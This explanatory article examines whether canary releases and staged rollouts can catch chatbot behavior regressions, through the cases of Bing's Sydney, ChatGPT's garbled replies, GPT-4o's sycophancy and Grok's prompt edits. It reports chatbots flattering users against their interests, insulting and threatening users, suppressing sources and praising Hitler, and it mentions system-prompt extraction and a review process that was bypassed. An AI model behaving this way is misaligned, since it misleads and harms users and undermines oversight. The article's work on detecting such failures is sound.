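# Can canary releases and staged rollouts detect behavior regressions in chatbots?

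## How a canary release works and what is claimed for it

In a canary release, the operator of an online service gives a new version to a small part of live traffic for a limited time, compares it with the old version, and then decides whether to release it more widely. The name comes from coal mining, where miners took caged canaries underground because the birds reacted to toxic gas sooner than people did. Software companies use canary releases mainly to keep a bad update from breaking or slowing a service for everyone at once. They often combine them with a staged rollout, in which a change goes to growing shares of users and the operator can stop at each step.

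Between 2023 and 2025, several chatbots, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, gave answers that were hostile, flattering, nonsensical or fixated on a political topic, while their servers kept replying as usual. Engineers disagree about whether ordinary rollout practice would have caught these faults, and the answer depends on what a canary release compares.

### From split traffic to a decision

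*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, describes the standard method. An operator needs a way to send the change to a subset of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a link between that judgment and the release process so that a bad result stops the release. The part of the service that receives the change is called the canary, and the rest, which stays on the old version, is the control.

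Google's example uses a small web application that returns simple facts, such as the price of a product. Suppose a new version has a defect that makes it fail 20% of requests. Releasing it to everyone would cause 20% of all requests to fail, while sending it only 5% of the traffic would cause 1% of all requests to fail (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01).

The same arithmetic can hide the fault. An engineer who watches a graph of the whole service sees an error rate of 1%, which may look normal for any service. She has to plot the two versions separately to see that the canary fails 20% of the time while the control hardly fails. If the gap between the two rates is too wide, the release system should pause and roll back, returning users to the earlier version, or call a person to investigate. If the rates are similar, the release continues.

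Running the two versions side by side means that both are measured over the same period. An operator could instead replace the old version outright and compare the service's metrics before and after, but Google calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for example, this would compare a business day with a weekend.

The canary also has to be large enough, and last long enough, to represent the full release, and it needs more traffic when requests are more varied. A chatbot canary needs an especially large amount of traffic because people ask chatbots almost anything, while the price-lookup service handles much the same query over and over.

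Google firmly recommends running only one canary at a time. Engineers find it hard to keep track of a system in several partial states, particularly in an emergency. Overlapping canaries can also contaminate each other's signals, so that nobody can tell which change caused a rise in errors. Running one canary at a time limits how often a company can release, so a company that releases daily cannot leave each canary running for a week.

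When some metrics need more data than a small canary provides, the operator can roll out the release in stages. During the small first stage, the operator watches only for obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages receive more traffic, which allows subtler comparisons.

Traffic teeing avoids exposing users to the new version. The operator copies live requests to it and discards its responses, perhaps after comparing them with the ones users received. Google notes that this takes more work to set up and does not adequately reveal risks in systems that carry information over from one request to the next. A chatbot conversation is such a system because a user's second message depends on the first reply.

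Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions and compares measured outcomes. Companies often run A/B tests to learn which version people like better or use more, but they usually run canaries for a narrower purpose, to check whether the new version is worse. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's automated service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, and passes or fails each one based on whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. The service can work with as little as five minutes of data, and a single failed check fails the release. Typical checks compare crash rates, the share of failed calls between programs, and the size of the data held in memory.

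The service does not check whether the system is healthy in absolute terms, so a product that got slightly worse with every release could pass every time. Google's handbook recommends checking absolute standards as well, but for a different reason. The canary and the control often share infrastructure, so a bad canary can degrade the control too, leaving little difference between them. The automated service also learns from experience what is normal for each system. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a release that has failed the check, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal.

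### Choosing what to watch

Once traffic is split, the canary's result depends on the choice of metrics. Google advises engineers to rank candidate metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would perceive, and to keep the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". Each extra metric needs its own definition of acceptable behavior. A loose definition lets bad releases pass, while an overly strict one fails good releases, and operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

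For the example service, the candidate metrics include processor use, memory, response codes, latency (how long a reply takes) and correctness. Google chooses response codes and latency, reasoning that failed or slow responses reliably indicate a problem. It gives no reason for leaving out correctness. The choice is sensible for many web services, but both checks would miss a version that promptly returned the wrong price with a success code.

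An engineer who ranked a chatbot's metrics by what users perceive would presumably put the quality of its answers near the top. Quality is harder to track than response codes and latency, which come with the system, because someone has to build a measure of good judgment.

There is little evidence on how much canaries help, and it comes from conventional software. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. Davidovich worked at Waze and Chamley at Google Cloud, and they don't show how the figure was calculated. They advise engineers to monitor latency, errors and saturation (how much more load a system can take). The estimate is therefore a reason to think that canaries work well against faults that show up as slowness, failure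 or overload, but it has little bearing on whether they can detect a chatbot that responds quickly but gives bad answers.

Their advice on testing the canary analysis itself would apply to chatbots, though. Before relying on the analysis, engineers should try it on a version they know is bad, breaking one on purpose if necessary. They should also run it on two identical versions, which should always pass. A chatbot company could similarly put a deliberately flattering model through its release process and see whether anything stopped it.

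### Limiting a fault and detecting it

A canary release has two benefits that are easy to confuse. It limits how many people a fault reaches, and it gives the operator a chance to detect the fault before the remaining users get it.

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and an update spoils one in five. If everyone gets the update, it spoils 200,000 conversations on the first day. If a canary release limits it to 5% of traffic, it spoils 10,000. The canary reduces the harm that day even if nobody at the company is paying attention. But if the canary ends after a day and nobody has noticed anything, the full release goes ahead and the update spoils 200,000 conversations a day from then on, so the canary has only delayed the full harm by a day. It may even have made the fault harder to notice, because public complaints, which have exposed the problem in more than one chatbot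 incident, are fewer when only one user in twenty has the new version.

It is particularly doubtful that a canary release can detect a behavior regression, which is a change that makes a chatbot's answers worse in content, character, honesty or judgment while the service still works. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant, and he pastes in accounts that show three years of losses. The old version points to the losses and suggests that he talk to an accountant. The new version calls the investment a brave act of faith in his family. Both replies arrive in four seconds, run to about 150 words, cost the same to produce and return a success code, so every operational metric (a measure of whether the service runs) is normal. The man may well thank the chatbot for the worse answer. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling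 users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

A change of this sort can enter a chatbot in several ways, one of which is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers have the model produce answers, score them with reward signals such as human ratings or automatic checks, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A new mix of signals can change the model's manner on every subject at once.

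Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, is much quicker. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed what Grok would say about Elon Musk and Donald Trump by adding one instruction, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. Operators also change the serving software, which loads the model and relays requests and answers. These changes aren't meant to affect the answers, but occasionally they do.

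These changes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Murphy and Underwood note in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that a user who queries "GPT-4o" at 16:18 has no guarantee of reaching the same system at 18:16. All these changes can, in principle, go through a canary release. Google's automated service already covers configuration and data as well as code, and a system prompt is in effect configuration.

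### The claim

The case for canaries is that tests before release never fully match real use, which few engineers would dispute. A chatbot's users will try things that no test author thought of. A canary exposes the new version to those users while the old one is still running and ready to take back the traffic. Defenders of canaries can accept that response codes don't reveal flattery and say that a company should add measures of behavior to the metrics it checks, then follow the usual procedure.

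Hanchung Lee, who writes about machine-learning operations (MLOps), applied this reasoning to the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in MLOps Community's *When Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (2025). GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Lee called the incident a classic failure of operations and described how three methods "could have potentially caught this error and minimized the impact".

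- With a shadow deployment, his term for traffic teeing, engineers would probably have seen the rise in excessive praise before any user did.
- With a canary on 1% to 5% of users and automatic rollback, the update would have reached a tiny cohort instead of, by his figure, 180 million monthly users.
- With an A/B test, a metric such as "creepiness" or "sincerity" would have declined over several sessions and triggered a rollback sooner.

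Lee claims only that a canary limits how many users a change reaches. He predicts detection from the other two methods, but only if someone measures praise, creepiness or sincerity, none of which is among the metrics Google or Waze recommends. He also had incomplete information when he first wrote. He blamed an edit to the system prompt and inferred from the suddenness of the change that OpenAI had not staged its rollout carefully enough. OpenAI later published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it disclosed that it had run A/B tests and that they had looked good.

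Lee saw part of the problem, suspecting that OpenAI had favored short-term signals such as thumbs up, which could make sycophancy look like an improvement on an early dashboard. He proposed measuring satisfaction over longer periods. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (2025), a follow-up on Grok, repeats the advice that shadow, canary and A/B releases should be the default, but does not explain what each would have caught.

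Better-known figures hold a broader and vaguer view. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem" in a TIME interview (*Yann LeCun*) and compared it to the decades of refinement that made jet airliners safe. He was talking about future superintelligent systems, and he proposed building in objectives that a system cannot violate, which is a matter of design rather than release procedure. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error behind aviation safety.

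Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, used cars as his model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025). He praised the "iterative deployment system" under which society watched what cars did and then required remedies such as seatbelts. By his account, the industry resisted seatbelts and had to be pushed, so evidence from use had not been enough by itself to change the product.

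OpenAI treats iterative deployment as a principle, arguing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from real use of the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) comes closer to describing a canary release. It recommends pairing testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

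These arguments support learning from use but leave open which measurements would reveal a decline in character or judgment. Nobody prominent seems to have made the strong claim in print that standard rollout practice, with its standard metrics, would have caught the chatbot regressions of 2023 to 2025 as a group. Lee comes closest, but addresses only one incident and qualifies the claim with "potentially".

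### The objection

In a 2025 article, reliability engineers Niall Murphy and Todd Underwood make the most developed case against relying on canaries for models. Murphy runs a company in the field, and Underwood leads reliability at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. They argue that classical methods assume a system responds predictably and its behavior depends mainly on its code. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its behavior depends as much on training data as on code.

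They accept that an operator who watches a canary for long enough can gain considerable confidence in a model, but they see practical problems. A model's behavior is sensitive to what users do, which changes over time, so gathering conclusive evidence may take longer than the release schedule allows. Companies also tend to run several models at once, and these can influence one another or leave engineers without a stable baseline.

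Running a control alongside the canary solves part of this problem, because a shift in users' habits affects both versions, but it does not shorten the wait. Google's rule of running only one canary at a time is meant to prevent the problem with several models, but the rule is hard to follow in a company that is always changing something.

Measurement is the harder problem. Standard alarms still detect when a model is down, but a quality alarm needs a metric and a stable threshold, and both are hard to define for open-ended answers. Murphy and Underwood consider it almost impossible to evaluate correctness in real time, partly because checking an answer would take roughly as much computing as producing it. Engineers can fall back on infrastructure alarms, but these will "miss many things that matter". The only method Murphy and Underwood regard as known to work is live user feedback, and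 they object that this makes customers responsible for quality control.

Murphy and Underwood also cite a talk that Brendan Burns of Microsoft gave at a 2025 conference of reliability engineers. Burns said that the company's Azure cloud service validated new models in its interface by having other language models judge the output and having staff press the equivalent of a thumbs-up button. Murphy and Underwood think this helps to weed out outrageous answers but does not give a clear gradient of quality. They also cite a 2024 survey in which half of the machine-learning practitioners who responded did not monitor their models' performance in production at all.

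Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, said of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI "could not measure a signal" showing that the model was weird. If he is right, a smaller or slower rollout with the same measurements would have led to the same decision.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that the literature on canaries concerns software that companies judge by "engagement or system metrics", and that few researchers have formally studied how well canaries transfer to models whose data shift over time. Their own experiments used predictive models on 13 data streams, where the right answer eventually arrives and can be used to score the canary. When retraining a model was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved overall results on 11 of the 13 streams, presumably because it had held back good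 updates as well as bad ones. These results apply only loosely to chatbots, which seldom get a right answer to compare with, but they show that a canary can worsen results even where performance is easy to measure.

The objection is weaker when applied to repairing a bad release. Murphy and Underwood note that building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months. But a company that has kept the previous model can go back to it, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025. It is still disputed whether the company's measurements will show that it should go back, and whether they will show this before everyone has the update.

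### Four questions for each case

The incidents and experiments differ a good deal, and saying only that a rollout "worked" or "failed" would not show where it did. The same four questions apply to each.

1. Did a small group get the change first? Some changes never pass through a canary. After Grok's outbursts about South Africa in May 2025, xAI said in a statement published by VentureBeat that the responsible edit had circumvented its review process.
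2. Was the fault visible in what that group saw? A fault that affects every answer will appear in almost any sample. One that arises only in long conversations, or with one user in a hundred thousand, may not appear at all.
3. Did any measure that the company was watching register the fault? Bad answers can sit in the logs while errors, latency and thumbs up all look healthy.
4. Did that measure decide the release? Staff may notice that something is wrong and still lose the argument to a favorable number.

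## Bing's chatbot in 2023: a limited preview that exposed bad behavior

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine and began admitting people from a waiting list. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) called this a limited preview. It planned to expand the preview to millions of people within weeks and said it needed real-world feedback to improve its models along the way.

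The preview was a staged rollout but not a full canary release, because Microsoft had no control group to compare the testers with. The fault that appeared was also not strictly a regression, since most of the testers had never used an earlier version. It was otherwise the kind of fault at issue here, because the service kept replying but some of the replies were appalling.

### The first weeks

Testers soon began publishing strange conversations. When Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, asked the chatbot what it knew about him, it called him "a threat to my security and privacy", according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. It repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, as he recalled in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*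 (2023).

The best-known conversation lasted two hours. The columnist Kevin Roose described it in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). When he asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide, it described dark fantasies. After about an hour, it wrote that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and that it loved him. For much of the second hour, it kept returning to its love for him whatever he said, and insisted that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then wrote about love again.

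At one point the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A generic error immediately replaced the message. Roose assumed Microsoft's safety filter had caught it. The chatbot's declarations of love stayed on the screen, presumably because nobody had built a filter for them.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in the first week, people in more than 169 countries were testing the product, engagement was up, and 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. The company also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". It expected that most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

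On February 17, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day in another post in the series *The new Bing & Edge*. The company said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Many testers wanted the longer chats back, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. The limits later rose from 10 and 120 to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, 2023), and on June 1 they reached 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023). In May, Microsoft had dropped the waiting list and opened the preview to anyone with a Microsoft account.

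Raising the limits gradually was a second kind of staged rollout. Each stage allowed slightly longer conversations rather than more users, and Microsoft could stop if the problems returned.

Microsoft was also changing the chatbot in the meantime. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) describes a fix that marked which words came from the user and which from the chatbot, because the system had been confusing the two. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said the fix had to be in place before Microsoft could raise the limits. In March, Microsoft reported that it had improved behaviors that made some replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

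### Why short tests missed the fault

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product's safety work, lists what Bing sent to the model each time a user wrote something: the new message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results. The first turn has no earlier conversation to include, but by the thirtieth, the chatbot's own replies may make up a good part of the input. Because a language model works from the text it receives, it is likely to continue in the same tone if those replies have become heated or romantic.

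Both explanations in Microsoft's first-week post are consistent with this. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Each odd reply then became part of the input for the next one.

A test set of short exchanges never produces such an input, however large the set is. Engineers could ask a model 100,000 single questions and learn nothing about how it behaves thirty replies into a conversation.

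Microsoft had not relied on single questions alone. Specialists tried to provoke harmful replies before the launch, and other testers looked for weaknesses without attacking the system. For harmful content, the company also built a partly automated test, which it described in April 2023:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to various kinds of harm.
2. A second chatbot used the templates to play the part of a user and talk to Bing.
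3. GPT-4 labeled the resulting conversations, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones.
4. Microsoft calculated from the labels how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft didn't say how long these simulated conversations were, and it kept extending the tests during the preview, so the February version may have been less thorough. Length was probably not the only problem. The new metrics that Microsoft named covered harmful content, claims without support in the sources, and jailbreaks (users' tricks for getting around a chatbot's rules). In tweets quoted in *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, Parakhin said that his team had been focusing on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security, and that the trouble with Sydney was "a genuine surprise". Even if a simulated conversation had lasted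 two hours and the chatbot had declared its love for the user, a test for violence or hate speech would have passed it.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, went too far when he told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Roose needed only one evening and no special equipment, and an equally patient employee could have had much the same conversation. Microsoft made a more defensible claim on February 21, when it said that internal testing would not typically find long and intricate sessions like these. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR, in a report that WHYY carried, that the company had not foreseen hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory.

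Some of the faults appeared in short conversations. The software developer Simon Willison retold one such exchange on his blog (Willison, 2023). A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing replied that the film was not out yet and would be released on December 16, 2022. Asked for the date, it gave February 12, 2023. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reported that Bing argued with other users who told it that the year was 2023. Microsoft's explanation about 15 or more questions does not cover a mistake like this. A modest set of everyday questions with one or two follow-ups might well have caught it.

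Live users supplied the long conversations that the tests lacked. If 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, a sample of 100,000 would contain about a thousand of them. But an average over all conversations could still hide the problem. If each conversation was rated once, and half of the long ones turned nasty and got a thumbs down instead of a thumbs up, the approval rate would fall by only half a percentage point. Microsoft would have had to look at long conversations separately to notice the problem, and it had no reason to do so until someone suspected that length mattered.

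### Complaints from India

Microsoft had already tested a chatbot called Sydney with a smaller group of users. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the replies Gupta posted. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) highlights another reply, in which the chatbot wrote, "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

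Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that the forum's support agent did not understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing. Another user wrote on the forum that the bot should be removed or fixed completely. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023), the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed to a December 5 post showing similar behavior.

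Parakhin said in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that some complaints seemed to have slipped past his team, Matsakis reported. Microsoft's spokesperson confirmed that the company had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and said that the lessons had helped shape the new Bing. The company did not comment on Gupta's exchange and referred Mollman to a general blog post about the preview.

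Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, but they are fairly convincing, since a complaint from November could hardly have imitated transcripts first published in February. It is less clear which model Gupta was talking to. Parakhin described the changes since the first version as gradual, starting from a model called Turing-Megatron and ending with the best model OpenAI had produced, and "earlier models" could refer to almost any point along the way. If Gupta had an older model, the complaint did not show how the one Microsoft launched in February would behave, but it was still a reason to test the new model in long, quarrelsome conversations.

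OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing to integrate its technology without training it more. The Wall Street Journal reported this, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies' relationship. If they were right, some of the people who knew the model best had doubts before any tester saw it.

### Whether the preview worked

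The Bing preview partly supports the case for staged releases, because a limited group got the chatbot first and the fault was plain in what they saw. Microsoft later said it was testing in the open to find atypical uses. It had asked for real-world feedback on launch day, so this was not just an excuse made up afterward. Microsoft limited chat turns ten days after the launch and kept the waiting list until May, by which time it had made several repairs.

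But the group numbered a million people by late February, according to Mehdi, who at the time dismissed the incidents as "literally a handful of examples" and said Microsoft did not regret the release. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people. He conceded that a company that tried to anticipate every kind of conversation might lose to its competitors.

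On the third question, the case offers little support for the claim. The figures Microsoft published in the first week were favorable, and engagement was a particularly poor guide. A two-hour conversation counts as heavy use whether the user is delighted or, like Roose, has trouble sleeping afterward. Microsoft mentioned two-hour sessions with thanks. Its search engineers had met the same problem in 2012, when a bug that made Bing's results worse led people to search more. A month after the launch, Mehdi again reported totals and averages in *The New Bing and Edge*, with more than 45 million chats and about three per session. That average doesn't show how the chatbot behaves after fifteen chats in a session.

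On the public record, people found the fault by reading and publishing conversations, and Microsoft introduced the limits a day after Roose's column appeared. Data on session length helped Microsoft decide where to set the limit, but there is no sign that Microsoft learned from any metric that it needed one. It may have had internal alarms that it never disclosed.

This way of finding faults would be hard to reproduce in an ordinary canary release. The Bing testers had signed up for something new and knew they were using it. Several were journalists, and Roose admitted that he had deliberately tested the chatbot's limits. A company usually picks its canary users at random and does not tell them, so a person who gets a bizarre reply cannot tell that it came from a new version and may close the window without reporting it.

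The Indian test was probably closer to those conditions, with little publicity and few people watching. Some of its users complained on Microsoft's own website. Gupta's post stayed there for almost three months before Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, drew attention to it. By then, Roose's conversation had been on the front page of The New York Times.

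## ChatGPT's nonsense replies in 2024 and Grok's prompt changes in 2025: the strongest cases for the claim

Bing's worst replies mostly came late in long conversations, which few of its testers had. In February 2024, ChatGPT answered ordinary questions with gibberish. In 2025, three changes to the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to leave out sources critical of Musk, bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations, and praise Hitler. Most of the ChatGPT and Grok faults were sudden and obvious, so a small trial should have had a good chance of catching them.

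### ChatGPT's garbled replies

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots of replies that made no sense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes one reply that invited the user to "share with there-forth combo desire". Another user wrote that he had been using the chatbot as he normally did.

OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), attributed the nonsense to a bug introduced by an optimization meant to improve the user experience. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, partly at random and partly according to probabilities it has calculated. Each token has a number, and the bug made the model pick slightly wrong numbers, which produced senseless strings of words. The error was in the inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's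 arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), and it occurred only in certain GPU configurations.

OpenAI announced at 23:40 UTC that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. By 00:59 it was monitoring the fix's effects, and at 07:14, about seven and a half hours after the first notice, it said ChatGPT was operating normally. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses* puts the end of the incident about nine hours later, at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time. Most users may have had normal replies well before either time, since the company seems to have found the cause early.

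OpenAI dated the optimization to February 20 but did not give the hour. It also did not say how many people got garbled replies or whether a small group had received the change first. Its first notice mentioned "reports of unexpected responses", which suggests that users alerted the company.

Several simple measures would probably have changed, because people who get gibberish tend to press the button for a new answer or give a thumbs down. Suppose users normally retry 3% of replies, the bug garbled a fifth of all replies, and users retried half of the garbled ones. The retry rate would then rise to about 12%. Random variation in that rate is only about 0.2 percentage points in a canary of 10,000 replies, so the rise would be far too large to be due to chance.

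A language check could have run without waiting for users to react. The simplest kind counts words that aren't in a dictionary, but it would do poorly on "combo desire", because both words are real. A better check takes a sample of replies and calculates the probability that a copy of the model known to work assigns to each word. Whatever the subject, ordinary prose gets fairly high probabilities and word salad gets very low ones.

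OpenAI might have been able to catch the bug without live users. An optimization of this kind is not supposed to change the answers, so engineers can give the old and new software the same prompts, with random word choice turned off, and compare the outputs. Small rounding differences are normal, so they would look for larger ones, such as nonsense replies.

The GPU configurations complicate all these methods. If the canary had run only on machines where the kernels worked correctly, it would have shown no problem. If the faulty machines had handled a small part of its traffic, the signal would have been much weaker. With 1% of replies garbled instead of 20%, the retry rate in the example would rise only from 3% to about 3.5%, which an engineer could easily mistake for normal variation. Google's advice that a canary should represent the full release therefore has to be applied to hardware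 as well as users.

This is the strongest of the four cases for the claim that ordinary rollout practice would have worked, partly because the fault closely resembled an ordinary software bug. But it would count against the claim if OpenAI turned out to have run a canary and missed the fault.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025 and soon had trouble with its opinions. It told users that Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, the social network he owns. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI fixed the first problem by adding a line to the system prompt. An employee then tried the same remedy for the second, adding an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

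Users found the line by getting Grok to print its instructions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits screenshots by a user called Wyatt Walls. The first reports appeared by February 23, and xAI removed the line almost immediately. xAI did not say how long the line had been live, but it can't have been in Grok 3's public prompt for more than about a week.

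Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder who led xAI's engineering, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI. He said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the line would help. eWeek reported that he also admitted code reviewers had missed it. He made no new promises, and Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that "the system is working as it should" because xAI had left the prompt open for users to inspect.

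xAI did not indicate that it gave the instruction to a small group first, and a canary would probably have missed the problem anyway. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 touches on who spreads misinformation on X. A canary of 10,000 conversations would then contain about five of them. Each answer would read well and cite sources but omit certain ones, so the rates of errors, retries and thumbs-down ratings would hardly change. To see the fault, an engineer would have had to compare old and new answers to the same question, and would have needed a reason to pick that question.

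But anyone who read the line before release could have seen what was wrong with it. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. *Grok Grok*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, blamed a company culture that let a newcomer push a new prompt alone, and suggested that the employee may have been anticipating what the boss wanted.

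### May 2025: South Africa in unrelated replies

On X, people can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the prompt for these replies. For several hours afterward, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* lists such replies to questions about HBO Max's new name, cuts to Medicaid and baseball player Max Scherzer's salary.

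Users noticed immediately. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. More than a day later, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, but it did not say who had made the change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI restored the earlier prompt.

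The fault may have affected replies on subjects other than South Africa. Fourteen senators and two members of the House later wrote to Musk about Grok's antisemitic replies. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) notes that Grok had also expressed doubt in May that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and that xAI had blamed an unauthorized modification for this too.

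A canary release would almost certainly have detected the fault. Suppose Grok normally mentions South Africa in one reply in 1,000 and the edit raised this to one in ten. A sample of 1,000 canary replies would then contain about 100 mentions instead of one. Nobody would have had to foresee the topic, because a program can list the words that are much more common in the canary's replies than in the control's. "Genocide" would presumably have been near the top of that list within minutes. Few companies would call this a standard metric, but it takes little work to build.

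A canary would have made no difference if the edit never went through one. xAI said that the person had circumvented its code review, and someone who can get around a review can probably get around a trial. xAI has not said whether it normally tested prompt edits on a few users first. A canary protects against this kind of edit only if the serving system blocks every new prompt from going to all users at once and no employee can override the block alone. Companies need a fast route for emergencies, such as removing a harmful instruction, but they could limit it to restoring an earlier prompt, or require a second person to approve anything else.

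### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt over that holiday weekend. The line told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, collects replies that got worse over the following days, from party-political answers to insinuations about Jewish executives in Hollywood. By July 8, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

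xAI blamed a different change. In a statement that the website *Groks instructies* reposted in full, it said that an update to the code that feeds the @grok bot had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update unexpectedly appended a set of old instructions to what the model received. xAI did not name anyone responsible. Staff saw "undesired responses" the next morning, and xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

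To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behavior changed. They identified three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said that together these led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

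Outsiders reasonably suspected the public line instead. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked that line to the posts and reported that xAI removed it on July 8. Willison at first made the same guess, then pointed out that the line about political correctness in xAI's explanation had never appeared in its published prompts. thezvi doubted that the public line alone could have caused the posts, but thought xAI should have tested it first even if the change looked innocuous. xAI's account also does not explain the partisan answers that users noticed after the weekend update.

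A canary would have helped with this confusion. If two groups of replies differ only in the code update, and only the updated group praises Hitler, engineers know to undo the update before they know which sentence in it is responsible. xAI had a rough version of this comparison by accident. It said no other service using its models was affected, which pointed to a cause specific to the bot on X.

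xAI described its release procedure in some detail. It tests each new model, then tests it again when connected to @grok, where staff check the prompt against the range of people who use X and try to provoke bad replies. After release, technical staff monitor the bot, with help from users' feedback. The statement contains no mention of giving a change to a small group first. It also leaves open whether staff had run the full tests on the July 7 update, which changed code rather than the model.

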